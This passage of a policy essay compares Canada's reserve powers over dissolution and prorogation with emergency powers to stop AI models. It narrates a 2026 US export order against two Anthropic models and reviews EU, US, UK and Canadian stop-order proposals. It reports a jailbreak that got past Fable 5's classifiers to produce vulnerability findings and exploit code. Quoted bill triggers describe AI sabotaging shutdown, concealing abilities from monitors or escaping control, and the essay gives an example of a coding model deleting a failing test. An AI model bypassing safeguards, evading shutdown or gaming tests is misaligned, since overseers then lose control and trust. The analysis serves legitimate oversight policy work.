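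The people involved did not share a belief in the rule either. Byng plainly thought he could refuse, and Meighen took office on that basis. King seemed to believe in a binding rule when he told Byng that he had to accept advice or take the consequences, but he later made the concession about Meighen's survival, and he spent most of that week expecting Byng to refuse Meighen an election. He could not have expected that if he thought every prime minister's advice was binding. King may have thought a prime minister lost the right to an election once the House had defeated him, but that is a narrower rule than the one he pressed on Byng.

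Monahan's point that nobody elected the Governor General is a very good reason to accept advice nearly always, but it is hard to find a good reason to accept it without exception. Even Dawson, the rule's ablest defender, had to allow an exception.

An absolute duty to grant elections therefore fails all three parts of the test. A more modest rule does better, under which the Governor General may refuse an election when the last one was recent and another leader has a reasonable chance of governing. This rule has precedents and a sound reason, and King accepted something close to it. But it only permits a refusal, and the 1926 precedent can support nothing stronger. When Russell calls 1926 a precedent, he means that the Crown kept the power to refuse. He does not claim that a Governor General facing the same facts would have to refuse again.

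The modest rule also applies mainly when no party has a majority. Forsey, in *The Courts and The Conventions of The Constitution*, shows how closely conventions follow political circumstances. Until 1868, a British government that had lost an election stayed in office until the new House voted it out, because many members were independent and their votes were hard to predict. Once parties were disciplined enough for the result to be obvious on election night, defeated governments began to resign at once. When third parties grew and made results uncertain again, the old practice returned for elections without a clear winner. King relied on it in 1925. Likewise, the Governor General has little reason to refuse a majority government an election, because nobody else could take over.

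### The Lascelles principles

The best-known list of conditions for refusing an election comes from Britain, and first appeared in a letter to *The Times* in May 1950. Sir Alan Lascelles, George VI's private secretary, wrote it under the pseudonym "Senex". The election that February had given the Labour government a very small majority, and people wondered whether the King would have to grant another election if the prime minister asked.

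Lascelles wrote that a prime minister could request a dissolution but not demand one. A wise sovereign would refuse only if satisfied that the existing Parliament could still do its job, that an election would damage the economy, and that another prime minister could govern for a reasonable period with a working majority. He wrote that all three conditions held when the Governor General of South Africa refused an election in 1939, and that they had appeared to hold when Byng refused one in 1926, but the third turned out not to.

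Green (2022), in *Yes, part of our [expletive] constitution is (or was) a letter*, points out that part of the British constitution is, or was, an anonymous letter about when the monarch can refuse an election. One of his readers objected that if nobody knows the criteria for refusal, the power is incompatible with the rule of law. The political scientist Iain McLean calls the old position "very unsatisfactory" because the letter was for decades the only authoritative statement on the subject. He welcomed simpler official guidance, under which, before granting a dissolution in doubtful cases, the monarch would normally want the parties to establish that no other government could command the confidence of the House.

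The simpler version is better because a king or Governor General can't predict whether an election would hurt the economy any better than the prime minister can. The House can determine whether somebody else can govern, sometimes within days.

### Three later requests

Later cases show how much depends on that question.

| Request | Time since the last election | Evidence of another government | Result |
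|---|---|---|---|
| King, June 1926 (dissolution) | Eight months | Private assurances, given after the refusal | Refused; Meighen lost a vote within days |
| Diefenbaker, February 1958 (dissolution) | Under nine months | None | Granted |
| Harper, December 2008 (prorogation) | Seven weeks | Written statements by a majority of members | Granted; the coalition collapsed |
| Clark, June 2017 (dissolution) | Seven weeks | A published agreement and a lost vote | Refused; the new government lasted three years |

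John Diefenbaker asked for an election at almost the same point in a Parliament as King had. His Conservatives had won 112 of 265 seats in June 1957, against 105 for the Liberals, and had quickly become popular. Forsey warned him that autumn that a majority would be a convenience for the government but "not, in itself, a public necessity". Diefenbaker said he agreed, but he made his request in February 1958 even though the House had not defeated him. Governor General Vincent Massey granted it with little controversy. Russell thinks Massey had no real alternative, because neither the House nor the country wanted the Liberals back. A recent election is therefore not enough to justify refusing another.

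Stephen Harper's request in 2008 was harder to judge because he asked for a prorogation. The October election had given his Conservatives 143 of 308 seats. The Liberals and New Democrats, who had 114 between them, planned to govern as a coalition with the support of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec party that favours independence. Michaëlle Jean prorogued Parliament on 4 December, four days before the House was due to vote on confidence.

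Forsey, who died in 1991, had foreseen the problem. In a 1984 note that his daughter Helen later published, he extended the right of refusal to prorogation. Chamberlain thinks Harper's tactic had the same defect as the game of ping-pong, because Harper could close the House whenever it was about to reject him.

Bowden replies on Parliamentum that prorogation only postpones a vote, because the same members return and can hold it then. Sir John A. Macdonald obtained a prorogation during a scandal in 1873, but the House forced him to resign when it returned, and a new government took office without an election. When the House returned in January 2009, it chose to keep Harper. Bowden also warns against treating an expected defeat as a real one. Paul Martin's government survived a budget vote in May 2005 because Belinda Stronach had left the Conservatives for the Liberals and the Speaker broke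 a tie.

He is right that predictions of this kind can fail. But the delay in 2008 also changed what members had to decide, because the Liberals replaced their leader during the break and moved away from the coalition. The length of a prorogation therefore matters a great deal. Hogg thought Jean was right partly because Harper had promised to face the House by the end of January. Russell thinks she would certainly have refused a request to keep Parliament closed until the following autumn. The three contested federal prorogations lasted 71, 53 and 62 days, so the exact limit is unknown.

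The clearest modern refusal of a request for an election came in British Columbia in 2017. Premier Christy Clark's Liberals won 43 of the 87 seats in May, the New Democrats won 41 and the Greens won three. The New Democrats and Greens published an agreement under which the Greens would support a New Democratic government, and in June they defeated Clark's government in the legislature. Clark asked for another election, but Lieutenant Governor Judith Guichon refused and called on the New Democratic leader, John Horgan, to form a government.

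Guichon was taking a risk too. Horgan's side had a majority of one, which it would lose in ordinary votes if it had to supply the Speaker, who votes only to break ties. A Liberal member later agreed to be Speaker, which made governing easier. But Guichon had much better evidence than Byng that another government could hold the legislature's confidence. The election was seven weeks old, Clark had already lost a vote of confidence, and the other parties had publicly promised to work together. The government that followed Guichon's refusal lasted until Horgan called an election in 2020, though Chamberlain notes that some commentators had described a possible refusal as a constitutional crisis.

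One provincial case makes it difficult to argue that the power to refuse an election ended in 1926, though it cannot bind a Governor General.

### Triggers that opponents can check

In most of these disputes the two sides accepted the same basic facts. King and Byng did not argue about how many seats each party had or when the last election was. In British Columbia, anyone could check that the two parties' 41 and three seats made 44. A Governor General who falsely claimed that a government had lost a vote would be exposed the same day, which limits the reserve powers even without a court's involvement.

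Public facts do not remove the need for judgement. Heard and Monahan disagreed about December 2008, but they could do so in public because neither needed secret information to follow the argument. In 1926 the public could not see everything Byng knew about the Progressives' intentions, because Forke's memorandum was confidential. People still find the strength of Meighen's support the hardest part of Byng's decision to assess. Russell says that parties promising to support a government should make that promise publicly, as they did in British Columbia.

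The facts behind an AI stop order would often be more like Forke's memorandum than like a seat count. Few people can run the tests that show whether a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon or can escape its operators' control. The developer may own the results, and publishing them in full could be dangerous. A minister who opposed the order could say the holder had exaggerated the danger, and the public would have no easy way to tell who was right.

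A statute could reduce this problem by making the trigger depend partly on events that outsiders can verify, such as a serious accident or a developer's failure to give inspectors access by a legal deadline. But a holder who had to wait for an accident could act only after the harm had happened.

Writing the trigger down would also involve the courts. Chamberlain, drawing on the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey, opposes turning conventions into law because judges could then rule on them, with the delays that worry Heard. An AI override has no conventions to rely on, so its trigger would have to be written down despite that risk. Courts could at least rule faster on a missed deadline than on a dispute between experts about what a model might do.

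A lost confidence vote is the clearest trigger for the reserve powers, but prime ministers can often delay the vote. Bowden points out that the government even chooses the days on which the opposition can bring its own motions. Forsey treated an attempt to escape a vote as a reason to refuse the prime minister's request. A developer that controls when its model undergoes a safety test could delay a bad result in the same way. The law should therefore let the holder of the override act when a developer cancels or postpones a required test, which anyone with the timetable can check.

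## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government made the AI developer Anthropic withdraw two frontier models, on evidence that hardly anyone outside the government and the companies involved could check. The same cabinet member issued the order and lifted it eighteen days later, so it was not an override in the sense used here. But it stopped a model that the public was already using, and it shows how one government behaved when it held that power itself.

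### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests. Without those safeguards, anyone could have used Fable 5 much as if it were Mythos 5.

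A jailbreak is a method of getting around such safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, found one while stress-testing Fable 5 that week. It led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon took the findings to the administration. Accounts differ over what its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials and when. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that he called the Treasury Secretary on Thursday about Anthropic's two models. The Financial Times, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported that he spoke to officials on Friday and raised broader concerns about frontier models.

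The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

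Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm commentary, describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. According to the Axios timeline, the 90 minutes ended almost three hours before the order came. The deadline applied to an informal demand. Commerce used its legal power only after Anthropic had let the deadline pass, and the order took effect immediately.

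### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs US export controls. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties.

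Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that evening that the rule meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If so, the nationality rule was a way to force a complete shutdown under an export law. Americans lost access to Fable 5 even though the law gave no grounds for cutting them off.

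### What the government disclosed

Lutnick's legal ground was the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. But he gave no facts to support this and, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic had to work out that the jailbreak was the reason. The letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In August, a group of senators still described the original concern as "undisclosed" in a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

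Anthropic complied the same evening but said the government was wrong. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and thought the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and ones that other public models could find too. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases.

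Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It wrote that government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay days earlier. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as wanting government to act in light of an outside assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

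Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but it later supported the claim with tests. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that nobody could have used the same gap for something worse.

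### Eighteen days of negotiation

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations and to let its own foreign staff use it, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, and it presumably came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to revisit the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

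He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

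Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the restoration went in stages and depended on evidence, and that existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect restoration. He is right that the staging was sensible. But nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had to show to get its models back, and some of its promises went well beyond repairing one classifier. Anthropic presents these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work with the government. That may be true, but a company whose main product is offline cannot easily refuse such requests. An official who can end a stop order by private agreement can ask for things that have little to do with the danger.

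### Whether export law reached this far

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule would need.

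Rozenshtein, a law professor writing three days after the order and before its text was public, thought the authority plausible. But it is unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user receives answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had said in three advisory opinions, the first in 2009, that remote use of software was not an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which it probably would not have needed to do if the law already covered it.

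Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Access on that scale gives away some of the technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument strained, because the regulations do not treat the possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it. The military-intelligence rule fits even less well, because it concerns a defined set of countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreigner.

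Anthropic negotiated rather than test any of this in court. thezvi guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but thought that getting that far would be hard and that suing would mostly end the chance of a settlement. A customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

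### The arguments for and against the order

The government had good reasons to move fast and say little. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, attackers could have started using it that night, and publishing the details would have shown them how. Officials also had some reason to distrust Anthropic's assurances. According to the White House, they had learned a couple of weeks earlier that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic ended that access. Officials say the company then dismissed Amazon's report, though a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem.

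Even harsh critics accept part of this. thezvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, says the White House must be able to demand that a model like Fable 5 go offline, and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

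But the need for speed and secrecy explains the first night much better than the two and a half weeks that followed. It also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 users already had the less restricted version, so a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards made no difference to them, and many were using Mythos 5 to defend their own systems.

Critics' first complaint is that the government had published no standard. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. An official later told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but a company reading the published rules could not have known that. Allies had no warning either.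 *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes businesses and government users in allied countries losing access overnight, with no contractual remedy.

The second is that the government was judging an opponent. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. "They screwed us," one official told Axios, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that "an attitude fix" might settle the matter. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but outsiders would have struggled to tell a spiteful decision from an honest one.

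Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce could impose the licence requirement by itself. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the government's own experts rated Fable 5's safeguards more highly than the order implied, though strong safeguards can still have a gap.

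The order soon affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary process. Canada's reserve powers also influence prime ministers even when they are not used. But a prime minister who wants to avoid a refusal knows roughly which requests are improper, whereas the developers had learned mainly to stay on good terms with the White House.

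### Compared with 1926

| | Canada, 1926 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Governor General, outside the cabinet | The Commerce Secretary, a cabinet member |
| Against whom | The prime minister | A company already in dispute with the government |
| Evidence | Public votes, seats and dates, and Byng's estimate of Meighen's support | Amazon's unpublished report and an internal assessment |
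| Rule | A broad legal power and disputed conventions | Export law, applied to model access for the first time |
| Who judged it | The House within four days, then the voters | The official who issued it, while Congress asked questions |

Lutnick's position was closer to King's than to Byng's. Byng used his power against the head of the government, but Lutnick used his on the government's behalf and, like King, had a stake in the outcome of his own decision. Unlike King, who needed Byng's signature, Lutnick could decide what the administration wanted and then order it.

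In both cases much of the checking came after the decision. Byng received the Progressives' assurances only after he had refused King, and Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report while the models were off. The House tested Byng's estimate in open votes, but the 2026 review was private, so the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of it and on Moussouris, whom Anthropic had shown the report.

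Neither man had a rule that told him when to act. Byng at least had arguments that both sides recognised, and he gave King his reasons in writing the next day. Anthropic received a citation to export law and a conclusion about foreign spies. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* contrasts this American style of discretion with Canada's preference for published criteria and reviewable decisions. That is a fair description of how Ottawa governs its own use of AI, but the reserve powers are about as discretionary as any power can be, and Byng was restrained by his dependence on other people.

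Byng's refusal to dissolve Parliament required Meighen to take office and defend it in a House that could vote him out. Lutnick could issue his order without anyone else taking responsibility for it, and no vote or deadline could end it. Members of Congress wrote to him and questioned Kessler, but they did not have to approve or reject the order. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such orders. The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional power to overrule the executive. Some members of Congress have since introduced bills.

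An independent holder of the power might have issued the same order on 12 June. Given Amazon's report and the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, could use the model, a suspension of a few days would have been defensible. But that holder would have had no lawsuit against Anthropic to consider and no use for the company's promises of research staff and computing power. If the order had also needed ratification, someone else would have had to defend it in public before it could run for eighteen days.

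## Emergency powers over AI, enacted and proposed

Howard Lutnick had to use export law against Anthropic because Congress had never passed a law for taking AI models offline. The European Union has such a law in force. A British proposal and an American bill would each give a cabinet member the power to do this, and an American advocacy group has outlined a version that would lapse within days unless the government went to court. Canada's government proposed such a power in 2022, but the bill died when the Governor General prorogued Parliament.

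None of these is an override in the sense used here, because the holder is always part of the executive. But their drafters had to settle most of the same questions, and they had the most difficulty with the trigger.

### Where each one stands

The European power is in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a category that includes frontier models. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. Just Security considers the Act's extra duties for the riskiest models thin, and notes that the EU is already cutting them back.

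Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote the American bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). His draft of 13 July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue stop orders through the head of the government's cyber-security agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

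Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed adding a new clause, NC12, to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential computer systems. The clause would let a minister shut down AI systems or whole data centres in an emergency. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP, and his eleven co-sponsors included Conservatives, a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent. According to Vaz (2026), in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Commons debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June. The bill went to the House of Lords without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then tabled a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) for 14 August.

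Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that peers were still pressing for the power in early September. At about the same time, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. The government rejected the kill switch about a week later, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC story.

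In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposes "vendor-related directions" as part of the government's own amendments to the bill. A minister could use one to forbid the operator of an essential service to use a particular supplier's product. This could remove a model from a power company's systems while leaving it available to the public.

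On 19 October the government tabled another amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that what seems to be the same clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refused. She objects that the government introduced it at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it.

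Her complaint about the timing is fair. But it makes some sense to ask for a power to inspect models before a power to stop them, because a minister who cannot examine a model will seldom know whether there are grounds for a stop order.

The fourth proposal is only an outline. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published it in August 2026 as part of a plan for federal regulation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would give a "residual emergency authority" to senior federal officials, informed by technical advisers. Congress would name the officials' offices in the statute, but ARI does not suggest which ones. The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

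### The Canadian clause that died with a prorogation

Under clause 17 of Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 (2022), a minister, in practice the industry minister, could order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to stop using it or making it available. The minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use created a serious risk of imminent harm. Once the minister filed the order with the Federal Court, it had the same force as the court's own orders. A company could ask the same court to review the decision under ordinary administrative law.

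The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so in 2022 it was unclear whether a general chatbot would count. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would list the main types of high-impact systems and add duties for general-purpose systems. The bill also defined harm narrowly, as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. This definition does not clearly cover an attack on an election or a military network.

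The minister could delegate the power to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. Under the original bill, the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's own department rather than an independent officeholder.

A House committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau advised Governor General Mary Simon to prorogue Parliament. She followed his advice, as Governors General usually do. The bill, Canada's first attempt at a power to stop AI systems, died because unfinished government bills do not survive the end of a session. The opposition parties had been promising to vote Trudeau out, so this was another prorogation that postponed a vote of confidence.

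Nothing equivalent has replaced it. The government's "AI for All" strategy of June 2026 combines targeted laws, public investment, safety institutions and voluntary codes. According to Just Security, the strategy does not name a clear oversight authority or create any specific means of enforcement against private companies. It relies on their voluntary compliance, which may not last once commercial pressure grows.

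Among recent Canadian bills, Bill C-8 comes closest to an emergency power over AI, though its powers concern telecommunications and cyber-security. As introduced in June 2025, it let the cabinet bar telecommunications companies from using a named supplier's products and direct the operators of critical systems, such as banks and pipelines, to take cyber-security measures. Such a direction might make a bank stop using a model, much as a British vendor-related direction would, but everyone else could keep using it.

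### The five questions

| Instrument | Who decides | Trigger | What may be ordered | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No set limit | EU courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill, July 2026) | Homeland Security Secretary | A "covered incident" has occurred | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown | No set limit | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
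| Last-resort powers (UK amendment; government opposed) | Secretary of State | An AI-related breach of computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk | Shutdown of AI systems or data centres | No set limit | Parliament may debate it; courts |
| ARI's emergency authority (outline, August 2026) | Senior officials named in statute | A model has caused, or risks causing, severe harm | A halt to development or use; recall | 72 hours, unless the government petitions a court | A court, then appeals |
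| Canada's clause 17 (died January 2025) | A minister | A serious risk of imminent harm | An end to using or offering the system | No set limit | Federal Court |

The instruments also differ in which companies they cover. Lieu's draft applies to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. A new company with no earlier revenue could therefore release a very dangerous first model and escape the law for months, unless the Secretary had already changed the definition. ARI's plan avoids this by using spending instead of revenue. It covers developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

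### What a holder could order

Lieu's draft allows the widest range of orders. The Secretary could stop a model from producing answers, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or shut it down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. These would make a stop order easier to use, because an official whose only choice is to turn off something that millions of people rely on will delay doing so.

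The British clause has no such middle course, since its main power is to direct a shutdown. Shutting down a data centre is especially blunt because it may also stop computers unrelated to the emergency. But the clause deals with the aftermath better than the others do, because before restarting, a company would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. This partly answers Perez's complaint that restoration is neglected, though the clause doesn't say who decides whether those steps are good enough.

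Under Article 93, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting anything. If the company offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding in a formal decision. Anthropic also negotiated its promises to the US government, but it did so while its main product was offline. Under the European procedure, the negotiation comes before any request, when the company has less reason to agree to unrelated demands.

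All this depends on the shutdown working. Under the Lords version of the British clause, operators who failed to install the necessary equipment or hold emergency exercises could go to prison for up to two years. Lieu's draft allows fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. But a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault could apparently avoid any fine by fixing the fault three weeks later.

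### Orders with no end date

Only ARI puts a time limit on the order itself. Its emergency orders would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court to extend them. The order would then stay in force during an expedited review, but it would lapse if the court had not ruled by a fixed deadline, which ARI does not specify. Under this rule, the order Lutnick issued on a Friday evening in June would have lapsed on Monday evening unless he had gone to court.

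Under Lieu's draft, by contrast, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, and the court has no deadline to rule. A model could therefore stay offline for months without approval from anyone outside the department.

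If a court is slow to rule, the model would stay offline under Lieu's draft but come back online under ARI's plan, even if the danger was real. ARI's risk seems the better one to take. The government can ask a court to hurry and can prepare its evidence while the order is in force, whereas a company fighting an open-ended order may have to settle before any judge hears the case.

British ministers would be only loosely accountable to Parliament. Within seven days of a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take "all reasonable steps" to arrange a debate in each House. The clause does not require a vote, and the shutdown would continue even if the debate went against the minister or never took place. Canada's House of Commons had a much stronger form of review in 1926, because it could remove the government that Byng's decision had put in office.

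The clause also offers companies less relief from the High Court than it appears to. In Sobel's text, a company can apply to the court if the minister has used separate enforcement powers against it, such as closing its premises after a suspected offence. This right does not expressly cover the original shutdown direction. Lord Clement-Jones's version adds a subsection on penalties, which shifted the numbering, so the references to the court's powers are now wrong. A company could presumably still challenge a direction through ordinary judicial review. But the clause's most useful remedies, including compensation, would not clearly be available for the shutdown direction, even though it would do the most damage.

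### What must have happened first

Lieu's trigger is a "covered incident", which must already have occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system has done something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system has concealed an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down;
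- the system has escaped control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is extremely broad because it does not require any harm. Suppose a company asks a programming model to repair software, and the model deletes the test that shows the fault. The model has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. The Secretary could then issue an order, though the response would have to be proportionate. Incidents this small are common enough that a hostile official would have many to choose from.

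In other ways the trigger is too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing, when a developer would most like to discover a problem. The Amazon findings behind the June order came from stress-testing and had not led to a known attack, so the Secretary probably could not have acted on them. That might have been a good result in Anthropic's case, but it would be a bad one if testers discovered that a model already in public use could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

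The draft mentions "credible risk" only where it describes the milder measures that companies might have to prepare, not in the section on emergency orders. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so a Secretary who relied on their reports might not hear of a loss of control until two weeks after the company did.

The British clause sets a lower threshold of harm but covers only a particular kind of event. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer system, and that the result could be catastrophic. A catastrophe here means large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before anybody died. But the clause would not cover a model that was giving people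 instructions for making nerve gas if no important computer system had been compromised. This limit probably exists only because the bill Sobel was amending is about cyber security.

Canada's clause 17 required only a serious risk of imminent harm, not an actual incident, which made it simpler and better suited to prevention. But its use depended almost entirely on whether the minister judged the risk "serious" and the harm "imminent".

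ARI's answer is the most careful because the standard rises with time. Officials could act when a model risked causing severe harm, but to keep the order in force, the government would need substantial evidence that severe harm was present or imminent. This suits a crisis because, like Byng, an official facing a dangerous model may have to act on a suspicion and confirm it later. Three days is a short time to confirm a suspicion, but it is long enough to discover that a report was badly wrong.

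Article 93 is already in force, but it does not make clear how much evidence the Commission needs to withdraw a model. Before demanding measures to reduce a danger, the Commission must have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The power to withdraw a model is listed separately, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article lets the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to demand that the model be made safer. An EU court would probably require good evidence anyway, since a withdrawal must be proportionate, but the article should include that requirement explicitly.

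The British government's proposal for vendor-related directions has the lowest threshold. The minister would need only to consider that a supplier's product creates, or could create, a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The minister could withhold the reasons on security grounds and forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists. Parliament would normally have to approve in advance the list of operators that could receive these directions, but it would have no say in individual directions.

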